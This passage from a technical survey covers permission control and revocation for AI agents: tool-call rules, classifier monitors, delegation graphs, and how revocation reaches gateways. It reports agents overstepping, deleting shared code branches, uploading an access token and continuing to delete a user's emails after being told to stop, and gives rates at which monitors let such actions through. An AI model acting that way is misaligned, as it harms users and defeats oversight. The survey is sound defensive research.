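According to Zhou and Zhang, a proposal called ETDI has providers sign each version of a tool's definition and state the permissions the tool requires. A gateway could then refuse any version that the company has not reviewed. But the signature shows only who issued the definition and that nobody has altered it since. The developer could change the program behind the tool without changing the definition, so the company also needs to control which version of the program it runs.

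Labels can go out of date in the same way. Yan's system labels a tool when it first finds it and stores the result. Relabelling the tool after every update would help, but the label might change even if the tool's effects had not. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels between runs. Ten clear-cut tools received the same labels every time. It therefore seems best to have a person confirm the label of any tool that matters to a revocation.

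### Tests of rules on tool calls

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to hostile text meant to redirect them. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent there and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, a similar test. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before, so Progent probably blocked few of the calls they needed. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

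In these tests, an older model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules, and every proposed change was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates would have widened the agent's permissions, so such reviews need not take much time.

These tests are weaker evidence about A2 than the low percentages might suggest. Progent is not meant to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. A2's mistake resembles those attacks, because sending bank details to suppliers was part of its job until the operator banned it. A model that writes rules from the clerk's request would reasonably permit such a message. The operator's own rule would still block the message if the rule's pattern matches the text.

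Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope groups operations by their OAuth scopes and calculates the smallest set of permissions that a planned task needs. It added 1 to 6 percent to the time a request took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18 and 60 percent of requests required the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. MiniScope doesn't protect against unwanted calls within a scope the user has granted, so if a clerk let A2 send e-mail, it would not stop A2 from sending the wrong account number.

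### Tests of classifiers that judge each call

Some harmful actions are hard to describe in a rule, so several coding agents use a second model as a classifier to decide whether to allow each call. Anthropic built one for its coding agent, Claude Code. Agents at the company had earlier misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, and had uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier would be on by default for several subscription plans.

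The blog gu-log (2026) reports results from Anthropic's own tests in March. A quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls. Adding a second, more careful stage cut this to 0.4 percent. It also raised the share of actions the system wrongly let through, from 6.6 to 17 percent in 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent in 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

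Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates in an independent test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The classifiers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and blocked 10 to 37 percent of legitimate actions.

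Much of the problem was that nobody had told the classifiers the rules. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files but did not say that it should delete only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the classifiers judge the same actions again:

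| Classifier | Wrongly allowed, original request | Wrongly allowed, rule added | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original figures differ slightly from those in the first run because the classifiers don't always return the same result for the same input. The samples are small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code, but the improvement is large, which is encouraging for an operator who already knows what to forbid. Details about the target also helped, but only once the rule was explicit. In a separate comparison across nine models, adding the rule cut the share of forbidden actions that the models approved from 58 to 9 percent. Adding the tools' earlier results and the current details of each target reduced it further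 to 1 percent.

Using a more capable model did not reliably make up for the lack of a clear rule. When Yang and colleagues gave the classifiers stronger models, Codex and Qwen Code made no fewer mistakes of this kind. Claude Code approved 1 of the 24 forbidden actions instead of 10, but the stronger model had refused all 197 requests that reached the classifier's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also wrongly blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

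Classifiers can also be much worse at judging some kinds of action than others. In *Parallax* (2026), a system that used a classifier to check every kind of action blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, mostly attempts to write or delete files, send e-mails or make web requests. The classifier, trained to recognise hostile text, mistook ordinary tool calls for attacks. When the system sent the kinds of action it had misjudged to a different check, it blocked none of the 50. A company with a similar problem could apply fixed rules to A2's e-mails and use a classifier only for actions that it judges well.

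Stating the rule also changed the agents' behavior. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with the rules included, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The operator should therefore add the ban to A2's instructions as well as to the gateway. But instructions alone are not enough. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, yet it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

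### Leaving the decision to a person

Many permission systems can allow an action, forbid it or ask a person each time. Yan's study suggests that asking can offer weak protection. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. Those who first set a rule for each kind of effect, such as spending money or deleting something, blocked about 40 percent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the system asked them about. The assistant still completed most of the actions that the user wanted. Some participants joined the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is somewhat uncertain.

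The invoice company's staff would know more about suppliers than these participants knew about the simulated day, and might be more careful. But a clerk who approves dozens of A2's messages a day could easily miss one wrong digit in an account number. If the operator has decided that A2 should stop sending bank details, the rule should forbid it outright.

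## Withdrawing authority from agents that delegate to other agents

A rule that stops A2 from e-mailing bank details may not stop a second agent from e-mailing them at A2's request. Many agents delegate part of their work, along with the authority to do it. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent given work this way can continue after its parent has changed the plan. An operator who withdraws a delegation therefore has to work out which agents further down the chain should also lose their authority.

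### Delegations as a graph

Suppose an invoice agent, A, and a refund agent, B, both use C, a shared agent that maintains supplier records. C in turn uses D to send messages. An arrow means that one party has given authority to another:

```
person -> A -> C -> D
person -> B -> C
```

A path authorises an agent if it follows the arrows to that agent from a person whom everyone already accepts as a source of authority. C has two such paths, one through A and one through B. If every agent had only one parent, withdrawing a delegation would stop everything below it. Shared agents like C make it harder to determine what a withdrawal stops.

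The company needs a separate graph for each permission. If A lets C read and change supplier records but B lets C only read them, C has two paths to the read permission and one to the change permission. Withdrawing A's delegation should then stop C from changing the records but still let it read them.

Liu and colleagues' VERA proposal also requires that the graph contain no loops. Agents often pass work back and forth, so VERA avoids loops by recording each handoff as a new event, with arrows that always point forward in time.

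### The agents that should stop

VERA assumes that delegations are alternatives, so an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one path to it survives. Write $G$ for the graph, $e$ for the delegation to withdraw, and $\text{reach}(G)$ for everyone that some authorising path reaches. The target of the revocation is

$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

that is, the agents that a path reaches before $e$ is removed and that no path reaches afterwards.

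The target consists of exactly the agents whose authorising paths all used $e$. If an agent is in the target, no path leads to it after $e$ is removed, so all its earlier paths must have used $e$. Conversely, if all of an agent's paths used $e$, removing $e$ breaks them all. The agent therefore had authority before the removal and has none afterwards, which puts it in the target.

A program can find the target by listing the agents reachable with $e$ in place, listing those reachable without $e$, and comparing the two lists. Liu and colleagues found that this took about two milliseconds on generated graphs of 2,000 agents.

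In the graph above, withdrawing A's delegation to C should not stop any agent, because C still has authority through B, and D has it through B and C. A common shortcut is to cancel the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it. This over-revocation would stop both C and D, and the refund work that B sends to C would fail unnecessarily.

The shortcut is correct when each delegation depends on exactly one earlier delegation, and some systems are built that way. iSHARE, a framework for sharing data between organisations, describes a model in which each delegation refers to the specific one before it. Revoking a delegation automatically ends every later one that depends on it. This makes revocation simple and leaves a clear record for auditors, but each record has room for only one parent delegation.

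Another shortcut fails when agents belong to different organisations. Suppose A and C belong to the invoice company and D belongs to a delivery firm:

```
person -> A -> C -> D
[--- company ---] [firm]
```

Withdrawing A's delegation to C should stop both C and D, since neither has another path. A revocation that covers only the company's own agents stops C but misses D, an under-revocation of one agent. Many existing tools have this limit. For example, an OAuth identity provider revokes only the tokens it issued.

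### Withdrawing two delegations together

Suppose the company closes a project and withdraws both A's and B's delegations to C. Withdrawing either one alone would stop nobody, because the other remains. Software that uses the original graph to work out which agents each withdrawal stops, then combines the results, would therefore stop nobody, although C and D have no path left once both delegations are gone.

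The correct calculation removes the whole set of delegations, $R$, before looking for surviving paths:

$$T(R, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R).$$

Software can also handle the revocations one after another if it updates the graph after each one. After the first removal, only B's path to C remains in the graph, so the second removal correctly stops C and D.

Liu and colleagues tested how often adding together the separate targets of several withdrawals misses an agent. In 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, they tried 39,991 sets of two to four delegations that led to the same agent. Addition missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. It missed 0.24 agents on average and five at most, so the error is usually small. The error is most likely to matter in an emergency, because an operator dealing with a stolen key or undoing a bad policy often withdraws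 many delegations at once.

### What the system has to remember

To withdraw a permission correctly, a company needs a record of who granted what, as well as a list of what each agent can do now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an example. An organisation grants a permission to one agent, which passes it to a second agent that will export some data. If the organisation then withdraws its grant to the first agent, the export should fail. But if the organisation had also granted the permission directly to the second agent, the export should go ahead. Before the withdrawal, the agents have the same permissions in both cases, so a list of current permissions can't show whether the export should be stopped.

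The number of histories that can produce the same list grows very quickly as agents are added. In a line of one person and ten agents, each delegates to the next, but an earlier member may also delegate directly to a later one, skipping those in between. There are 45 possible shortcuts of this kind. None of them changes who can reach whom, so $2^{45}$ different graphs, more than 35 trillion, produce the same list of current permissions. Choi and colleagues prove that any two of these graphs require different decisions after some series of revocations. To tell the graphs apart, the company only has to keep the record of which shortcuts exist, which takes 45 yes-or-no entries.

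It is also safer to have ordinary software check delegations against a complete record of grants than to let a model keep track of them. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of cases that looked alike but required opposite decisions, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. With a short extract of the events, the models got at most 2 of 16 pairs right. When the researchers added a trusted "allow" or "deny" for each case, the models got 15 or 16 right. A short extract can leave out the grant that decides the case, so the low scores do not prove that the models reasoned badly. But in a separate test, models sometimes gave wrong answers even when their notes contained enough information.

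### Checking a revocation at another company

The delivery firm in the cross-company example has to know that D should stop, and it may not want to take the invoice company's word for it. VERA lets the firm check this from signed records:

1. When A delegates to C, A's organisation signs the delegation. C's organisation adds it to a signed list of all the delegations C has accepted.
2. To withdraw the delegation, A's organisation signs a notice that names it.
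3. Whoever announces the result supplies a list of the agents that should stop. For every other agent, they supply one signed path with no withdrawn links.
4. The firm checks that the stopped and surviving agents together match a signed roster. It also checks the signed list of each stopped agent, to confirm that any delegation still in force comes from another stopped agent.

Without the signed lists, someone could leave out B's delegation to C and make C appear to have no authority. The software rejected all 40 such forgeries in one test. It cannot detect when an organisation signs contradictory records, and Liu and colleagues leave delivering revocation notices to other systems.

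Only the organisation that made a delegation can withdraw it. This protects B's work from A, but limits what an operator can do about a shared agent. If B belonged to a third company, the invoice company could end only its own relationship with C. To stop C altogether, it would need the third company's help, or whoever runs C would have to disable C's identity.

### Tests on replayed and generated graphs

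Liu and colleagues ran small programs built with LangGraph, a popular framework for connecting agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, which produced 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. Eight involved an agent that several organisations shared. Because the repeats were nearly identical, they mainly confirmed that the software behaved consistently, and the 500 traces provide less evidence than 500 different cases would.

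The researchers then simulated withdrawing delegations. In 320 cases, the agent that lost a delegation had another parent. In all of them, VERA's target kept the agent running, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it. This result follows from the definitions, so it confirms that the software calculates the target correctly but provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

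In a larger set of 1,960 simulated withdrawals, the shortcut of cancelling everything below stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7 percent of cases. Cancelling only within one organisation was right in 49 percent, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the target crossed into another organisation. These rates depend on the workflows the researchers wrote, so a company whose agents rarely share helpers should expect fewer errors.

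In generated graphs of 100 agents, cancelling everything below a revoked agent stopped an average of 5.9 agents that should have kept working, or about 6 percent of the total. In graphs of 2,000 agents, the average was 79.7, or about 4 percent. The method used to generate these graphs gives most agents several connections, so shared agents may be far more common in them than in practice.

Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had a point with more than one parent. The simulation left out the 29 graphs that contained loops, and only 8 of the remaining 18 had such a point. The graphs show the order in which a program's steps can run, which may not match who gave authority to whom.

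All of these results come from replays and constructed graphs. Nobody has yet published a record of how operators revoke delegations between working agents, or of how many agents they stop by mistake.

### Whether one surviving path should be enough

VERA's target is sound only if any surviving path is enough for an agent to keep its authority. This assumption suits a company that has simply finished using a shared agent, because if A no longer needs C, there is no reason to interrupt B.

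Withdrawing a single delegation works much less well when the agent itself is faulty. If the operator withdraws A's delegation because C has been sending suppliers the wrong bank details, B's delegation keeps C running, and C may make the same mistake in B's work. VERA has worked correctly, but to stop C the operator needed to revoke C's identity or all of the delegations to C. Liu and colleagues accept that disabling a whole agent is appropriate in some cases, such as when someone has stolen its key.

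A surviving path may also carry narrower authority than the one that was withdrawn. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats each delegation as a kind of contract with its own conditions, such as a time limit or a requirement that the agent work inside the company's network. If B's delegation to C applies only inside the network, C should keep its authority there and lose it elsewhere. The enforcement point has to check the conditions at each request, because a path in the graph may not be valid at that moment.

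There is a further difficulty with work that C is already doing for A. C still has authority from B, so it could finish A's job and present B's authority as its justification. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call this laundering. In their design, each piece of work records which authority it relies on. After a revocation, C can continue a job under B's authority only through an explicit switch. The system checks that B's authority covers the same remaining operation, allows no wider effects and issues a receipt that works once. Jobs that fail this check have to end, although C itself keeps running for B. (Work that A had already placed in a queue before the revocation needs separate treatment.)

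The same problem affects D. In Choi and colleagues' records, each delegation is tied to one earlier delegation. If C appointed D under A's authority, withdrawing A's delegation to C would end D's authority even though C still has authority from B. VERA would let D continue. Choi and colleagues avoid the conflict by testing only cases in which the two approaches agree. For the invoice company, the stricter rule makes sense if C appointed D solely for A's work, and VERA's rule if D is a general helper. The graph of arrows does not show which role D has, so C would have to record it when it appoints D.

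### When two approvals are required together

Some permissions need more than one approval at the same time. The invoice company might let C change a supplier's bank details only if both A and B have authorised it. A and B are then joint rather than alternative sources of authority, so withdrawing either delegation should stop C from changing the details.

Joint approval reverses the result in the shared-agent graph. Withdrawing A's delegation to C should now stop C, and also D, whose only authority comes from C, so cancelling everything below that delegation stops exactly the right agents. VERA's target would leave both agents running, an under-revocation of two. Liu and colleagues state that their target does not cover joint approval, so this limits where it can be used but is not a flaw in the proof.

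Zhu and Wang handle both kinds of authority by listing every smallest set of approvals that would be sufficient. If A and B are alternatives, the sets are $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. If both are required, the only set is $\{A, B\}$. The same idea works for delegations. Write $\mathcal{S}(v)$ for the sufficient sets of agent $v$ and $R$ for the delegations that the operator withdraws. The agent loses its authority if

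$$W \cap R \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } W \in \mathcal{S}(v),$$

that is, if every sufficient set has lost at least one member. VERA's rule is the special case in which each sufficient set consists of the delegations along a single path.

A company can also require a minimum number of approvals. Liu and colleagues say this rule, too, would need a different target. If C has three approvals and needs two, withdrawing one leaves enough, so the operator must withdraw two to stop C. In general, an agent that has $n$ approvals and needs $k$ keeps its authority until the operator has withdrawn more than $n - k$ of them. As with alternative paths, adding the separate effects of two revocations does not give their combined effect.

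Zhu and Wang included both kinds of authority in a set of 17 test cases. In one, work that had started under A's authority continued under B's after an explicit switch. In another, an action that needed approval from both A and B had only B's, and the system rejected it. All 17 cases produced the expected results, but the tests ran on a local simulation without real outside services, and only one case covered each of these two situations.

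The arrows in the graph look the same whether approvals are joint or alternative, so the company has to record which rule applies to each agent and permission when it sets up the delegations. If nobody knows which rule applies, it seems safer to assume joint approval for payments and changes to bank details, where wrongly stopping an action usually does less harm than wrongly permitting one. For reading ordinary records, treating the delegations as alternatives would avoid needless interruptions.

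### Eight ways to revoke a delegation

Database researchers faced these choices long before AI agents existed. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified ways to withdraw permissions by three questions:

- Does the revocation affect only the immediate recipient (local), or also those who received their authority through the recipient (global)?
- Does it leave other parties' grants to the recipient in place (weak), or also remove grants from parties who depend on the revoker (strong)?
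- Does it delete the permission, so that someone can grant it again, or add a lasting prohibition that overrides new grants (negative)?

The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight schemes. In *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, Aucher, Barker and colleagues set out step by step what each of the four deleting schemes does. The table applies these four to two small graphs in which A withdraws its delegation to C. The first graph is a chain from A to C to D. The second adds delegations from A to B and from B to C.

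| Scheme | Who stops in the simple chain | Who stops if B has also delegated to C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local | C | Nobody |
| Weak global | C and D | Nobody |
| Strong local | C | C |
| Strong global | C and D | C and D |

VERA's target matches the weak global scheme. Aucher and colleagues explain that this scheme suits someone who has lost trust in the recipient but is willing to let other parties judge for themselves. It is a reasonable fit for two independent companies that share an agent, but a poor one for a single operator who runs all the agents and has found a fault in C. That operator probably wants C to stop, even if others have vouched for it, and can do this in VERA by withdrawing all the delegations to C as one set.

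Local revocation suits cases where the permissions someone granted to others should remain after their own are withdrawn. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, give the example of an employee who moves to another position. Similarly, a company might replace C with a newer version but want D to continue. In the local schemes, A takes over as D's direct source of authority. VERA has no such scheme, but A could delegate directly to D and then withdraw its delegation to C.

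The choice between deletion and prohibition matters because agents can quickly delegate again. If the operator deletes B's delegation to C while B still needs a helper, B may issue a new one seconds later. A prohibition would prevent this until someone lifts it. VERA revokes individual delegations, so a new delegation from B to C would presumably count as a new path.

Prohibitions, however, make it harder to work out who has access. A prohibition may come from someone whose authority another prohibition has removed, so the system has to consider how they interact. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found that two earlier definitions, including the one from 2001, could wrongly grant a person access even when every path to that person contained someone who had prohibited it. A safer definition avoids this,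 but deciding who has access then becomes NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. VERA's target, by contrast, takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The problem becomes manageable if the company limits the length of delegation chains or allows each agent only one parent. Limiting the length seems sensible for agents anyway, since a short chain is easier to trace.

The 2001 schemes can also give different results depending on the order of two actions. In an example from Cramer and Casini, A has authorised both B and C. B is about to authorise C as well, and A is about to carry out a strong global deletion against B. C keeps its access if the deletion comes first but loses it if B's grant comes first, even though A never withdrew its own grant to C. People might rarely run into this, but agents that delegate many times a minute could do so often.

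Deletion has another drawback if the company lets one agent revoke the authority of others. Cramer and Casini point out that if a user with the power to carry out strong revocations turns out to be untrustworthy, taking away that power does not restore the permissions the user deleted, because the system keeps no trace of them. In their own framework, strong revocations are always prohibitions, which lose their effect when the revoker loses the power to issue them. If an attacker took over a monitoring agent and used it to shut down A, B and C, the operator could restore all three under this framework by withdrawing the monitor's authority.

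## How a revocation reaches the systems that enforce it

An agent can carry on even after an operator withdraws the right credential or delegation. The identity provider records the change first, and the gateway or mail service that has to refuse A2's next request may still be using older information.

### Why a revoked credential keeps working

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity provider. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, Azure DevOps can take up to an hour to detect that a user's account has been deleted if it waits for the current token to expire.

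Services may also keep copies of permissions. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Entra says that changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange Online, although some policy updates now take two hours. If the company removes a clerk from a group that can approve payments, the clerk could keep that power until the next day. For urgent changes, Microsoft recommends also revoking the user's sessions.

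Finally, the message announcing a revocation can get lost. This can happen even after a computer has confirmed receiving it, if that computer then fails to pass it on.

Whatever the cause, each unwanted call A2 makes in the meantime adds to the under-revocation. Operators can limit it in four main ways: short expiry, a check with the issuer at each use, pushed events and heartbeats.

### Short expiry

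The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire soon and to refuse to renew them after a revocation. If an agent makes $\lambda$ calls a minute and its token has $r$ minutes left, it can still make about

$$N = \lambda r$$

calls. If the operator revokes the token at a random moment in its life $L$, the remaining time averages $L/2$.

Suppose A2 sends five e-mails a minute. With a one-hour token, it could send up to 300 more after the revocation, and 150 on average. A five-minute token would reduce this to 25 at most and about 12 on average.

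However, tokens with shorter lifetimes need more renewals, especially for agents, because a long task can outlast its first token, as South points out. A thousand agents make about 17 renewal requests a minute with one-hour tokens and 200 with five-minute tokens. Agents with shorter-lived tokens also stop working sooner if the identity provider is down. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes, which it calls a "blunt object", and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

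### Asking the issuer at each use

A service can instead send each token it receives to the identity provider and ask whether the token is still valid. This check is called introspection in OAuth. If the service doesn't store the answers, a revocation takes effect on A2's next call.

This creates much more traffic. At five e-mails a minute, A2 would cause 300 checks an hour instead of one renewal. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) simulated ten ways to distribute revocations. Checking every request took 600 messages per gateway, while fetching a signed list of revocations every ten seconds took six.

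The service also has to decide what to do when it gets no answer. If it accepts the token, a revoked agent can continue during an outage. If it refuses, every legitimate agent stops too. In the simulation, with a fifth of the paths blocked, refusing reduced availability for legitimate work by 20 percentage points. The invoice company might accept that loss of availability for payments, where one wrong call can be costly, and rely on short-lived tokens for reading the ledger.

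### Pushed security events

With pushed events, the identity provider notifies services when something changes, so they do not have to keep checking. The OpenID Foundation approved two standards for this, and a related third, in September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a transmitter, such as an identity provider, sends signed messages to a receiver, such as a mail service. The transmitter can push each message, or the receiver can poll, regularly collecting any waiting messages.

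*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what the messages mean, including those for a revoked session, a changed credential and a change to the information in a token. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so a company could use it for agents. A message can give the time of the revocation and the time the transmitter issued the message, which lets a receiver measure part of the delay.

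Microsoft's version has been generally available since January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). When an administrator revokes a person's access, it works as follows:

1. The person's program already has an access token from Entra.
2. The administrator revokes the person's refresh tokens, and Entra sends an event to the service.
3. The program presents its access token, which has not expired. The service finds the event and refuses the request.
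4. The service's reply tells the program to get a new token. Entra checks its conditions again and asks the person to sign in.

Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes, during which A2 could send 75 e-mails. Restoring access can take longer. If an administrator disables an account and immediately re-enables it, Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the change.

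Because events can end a session early, Microsoft extends the life of these tokens to as much as 28 hours, which it argues makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lives "aren't necessarily good". Their safety depends largely on whether the events arrive. If an event were lost at the start of a 28-hour token's life, an agent working at A2's rate could send 8,400 e-mails before the token expired.

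Support for software is also narrower than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the developer has opted in. It excludes managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages. It responds when a service principal is disabled, deleted or found to be high-risk.

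An administrator can trigger the last of these by marking an application as compromised. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that this works only if the application's tokens carry a particular entry, and asks whether other software makers will follow Microsoft in adding it. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports an undated test in which requests to Graph could still succeed up to 24 hours after Entra issued the token, even though the tester had deleted the service principal. Microsoft may have fixed this since, but a company should run the same test with a test agent.

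The standards allow a revocation to have no effect in several ways. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether a receiver must act on an event or may treat it as information. A transmitter may drop events while a stream of messages is paused, and it keeps none while the stream is disabled. The transmitter may also set a time limit for inactivity. For pushed messages, only the receiver's requests to manage the stream count as activity, so a receiver that accepts every event but makes no such requests could still time out.

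A receiver can request a test message to check that a quiet stream still works. The test confirms delivery, but not that the gateways behind the receiver will block anything. To help products work together, the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for three kinds of event, though it does not require every product to support all three.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

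A credential can also depend on a regular sign that somebody still authorises the agent. No revocation message then has to arrive, because the credential stops working when the signs stop. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes such a design, HBHC, for agents that start other agents. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to the agents it started.
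2. Each of those agents attaches a recent heartbeat to its requests and signs them with its own key.
3. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do this without contacting anyone. If the operator stops the parent, the agents below it lose access within

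$$W \leq W_{\max} + \Delta h + \epsilon,$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the maximum age of a heartbeat, $\Delta h$ is the time between heartbeats and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the parent's and the service's clocks. With accurate clocks, the recommended settings give a limit of 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2.

Deochake's claim of a 90-fold reduction compares this 40-second limit with the full one-hour (3,600-second) life of an OAuth token. Compared with the life of a five-minute certificate, the reduction would be 7.5-fold. If a service's clock is 30 seconds behind, the limit rises to 70 seconds and the reduction relative to the OAuth token falls to 51-fold.

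Tests with live agents used shorter settings, with a limit of 20 seconds. In one test, five agents kept calling tools after Deochake stopped their parent. They made 175 calls during the 44.7-second test with ordinary tokens, but with heartbeats they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. The call rate was almost the same in both cases. At that rate, the agents with ordinary tokens could have made nearly 14,000 more calls before the tokens expired.

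Another test had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 helpers. Stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. This supports the design's central claim that a stop spreads down the hierarchy. But Deochake ran the tests in a sandbox and has not tried the design on real infrastructure spread across regions, where heartbeats would be more likely to be lost.

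Lost heartbeats can also stop agents that nobody meant to revoke. In a simulation that lost 10 percent of heartbeats at random, services refused only 0.15 percent of legitimate requests, because an agent had to miss several heartbeats in a row before it was refused. A complete loss of contact with the parent would freeze every agent below it after about 40 seconds. The parent can prevent this by supplying heartbeats in advance, but the agents could then keep working for longer after a revocation.

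HBHC has other limits. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can keep producing heartbeats until services reject the key, which again requires a message. The design also assumes each agent has one parent, so it doesn't directly cover a shared agent like C. To stop only one agent, the parent stops sending it heartbeats. But the same heartbeat works for every agent under that parent, so the excluded agent could get one from a sibling. This seems a particular risk if agents forward heartbeats to one another, one of the delivery methods Deochake suggests.

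### Delay, load and loss of service

The table compares the remedies for an agent that makes five calls a minute, assuming that clocks are accurate and the identity provider refuses renewals after a revocation.

| Remedy | Longest usual delay | Calls still possible | Regular traffic for one agent | If a connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 60 minutes | 300 | 1 renewal an hour | Agents work until their tokens expire |
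| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 25 | 12 renewals an hour | The same, but they stop much sooner |
| Check at each use | Until the next call | None | 300 checks an hour | The service refuses everyone or accepts revoked tokens |
| Pushed event, as in Entra | 15 minutes | 75 | Few messages, mostly when something changes | A revoked token may work for up to 28 hours |
| Heartbeat every ten seconds | 40 seconds | 3 or 4 | 360 heartbeats an hour | All agents below the parent stop |

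A company can combine these methods. Liu and colleagues simulated a system that pushed revocations to gateways and let the gateways get any they missed from one another and from a readable log. When a fifth of the deliveries were blocked, each gateway let through an average of 0.9 revoked calls, compared with 50.5 when gateways fetched a log every ten seconds.

The repair system used eight messages per gateway, just within the researchers' limit of 8.1. When they blocked half the deliveries, it used 9.5 and failed their test, although it still let through only 1.7 revoked calls. Fetching the log passed the test both times. A company that can handle a few more messages might reasonably prefer the repair system.

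A heartbeat design modelled on HBHC failed the same test, partly because it used 12 messages per gateway. The test also required an explicit record of each revocation, which the design does not produce because it revokes access by stopping the heartbeats. The result therefore provides little evidence about how quickly heartbeats stop an agent.

### Six stages of a revocation

An administrator who clicks "revoke" may get a message of success long before any gateway blocks a call. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

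| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The transmitter has put a signed message in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has installed the block and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has come through those gateways during a set period |

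Write $G$ for the gateways that might accept the revoked delegation $e$, and $W$ for the period of observation. The revocation is complete if

$$C0(e) \land \bigwedge_{g \in G} \big(C4(g,e) \land C5(g,e,W)\big),$$

that is, if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has installed the block and no forbidden effect has followed through any of them. Stages C1 to C3 show progress but do not count towards the verdict.

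Records that end at C3 cannot show whether a revocation is complete. Consider two cases in which the receiver stores the message and the records up to C3 are identical. In the first, all the gateways then install the block. In the second, the message fails to reach one gateway, which lets a forbidden call through. The revocation is complete only in the first case, but anyone who has only the records up to C3 must give the same answer for both, and so will be wrong about one of them.

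The argument rules out a common shortcut, but it would not apply if the company had a further guarantee, such as gateways that block everything when they lose contact with the receiver.

Receipts from the gateways are better evidence, but they don't show whether a forbidden call took effect before the block was in place or despite it. For C5, the operator needs a record from where the effect occurs, which in the invoice case could be the mail service's own list of messages from A2. Even then, the verdict covers only the known gateways, the observed calls and the chosen period.

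Liu and colleagues built software that applies these rules and compared it with two simpler rules in eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. Treating C3 as completion gave the wrong answer in seven cases and treating C4 as completion did so in five, while the full set of rules was right in all eight. The researchers designed the cases to expose such errors, so the results do not measure how often the simpler rules fail in practice.

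### One receiver cut off from its gateways

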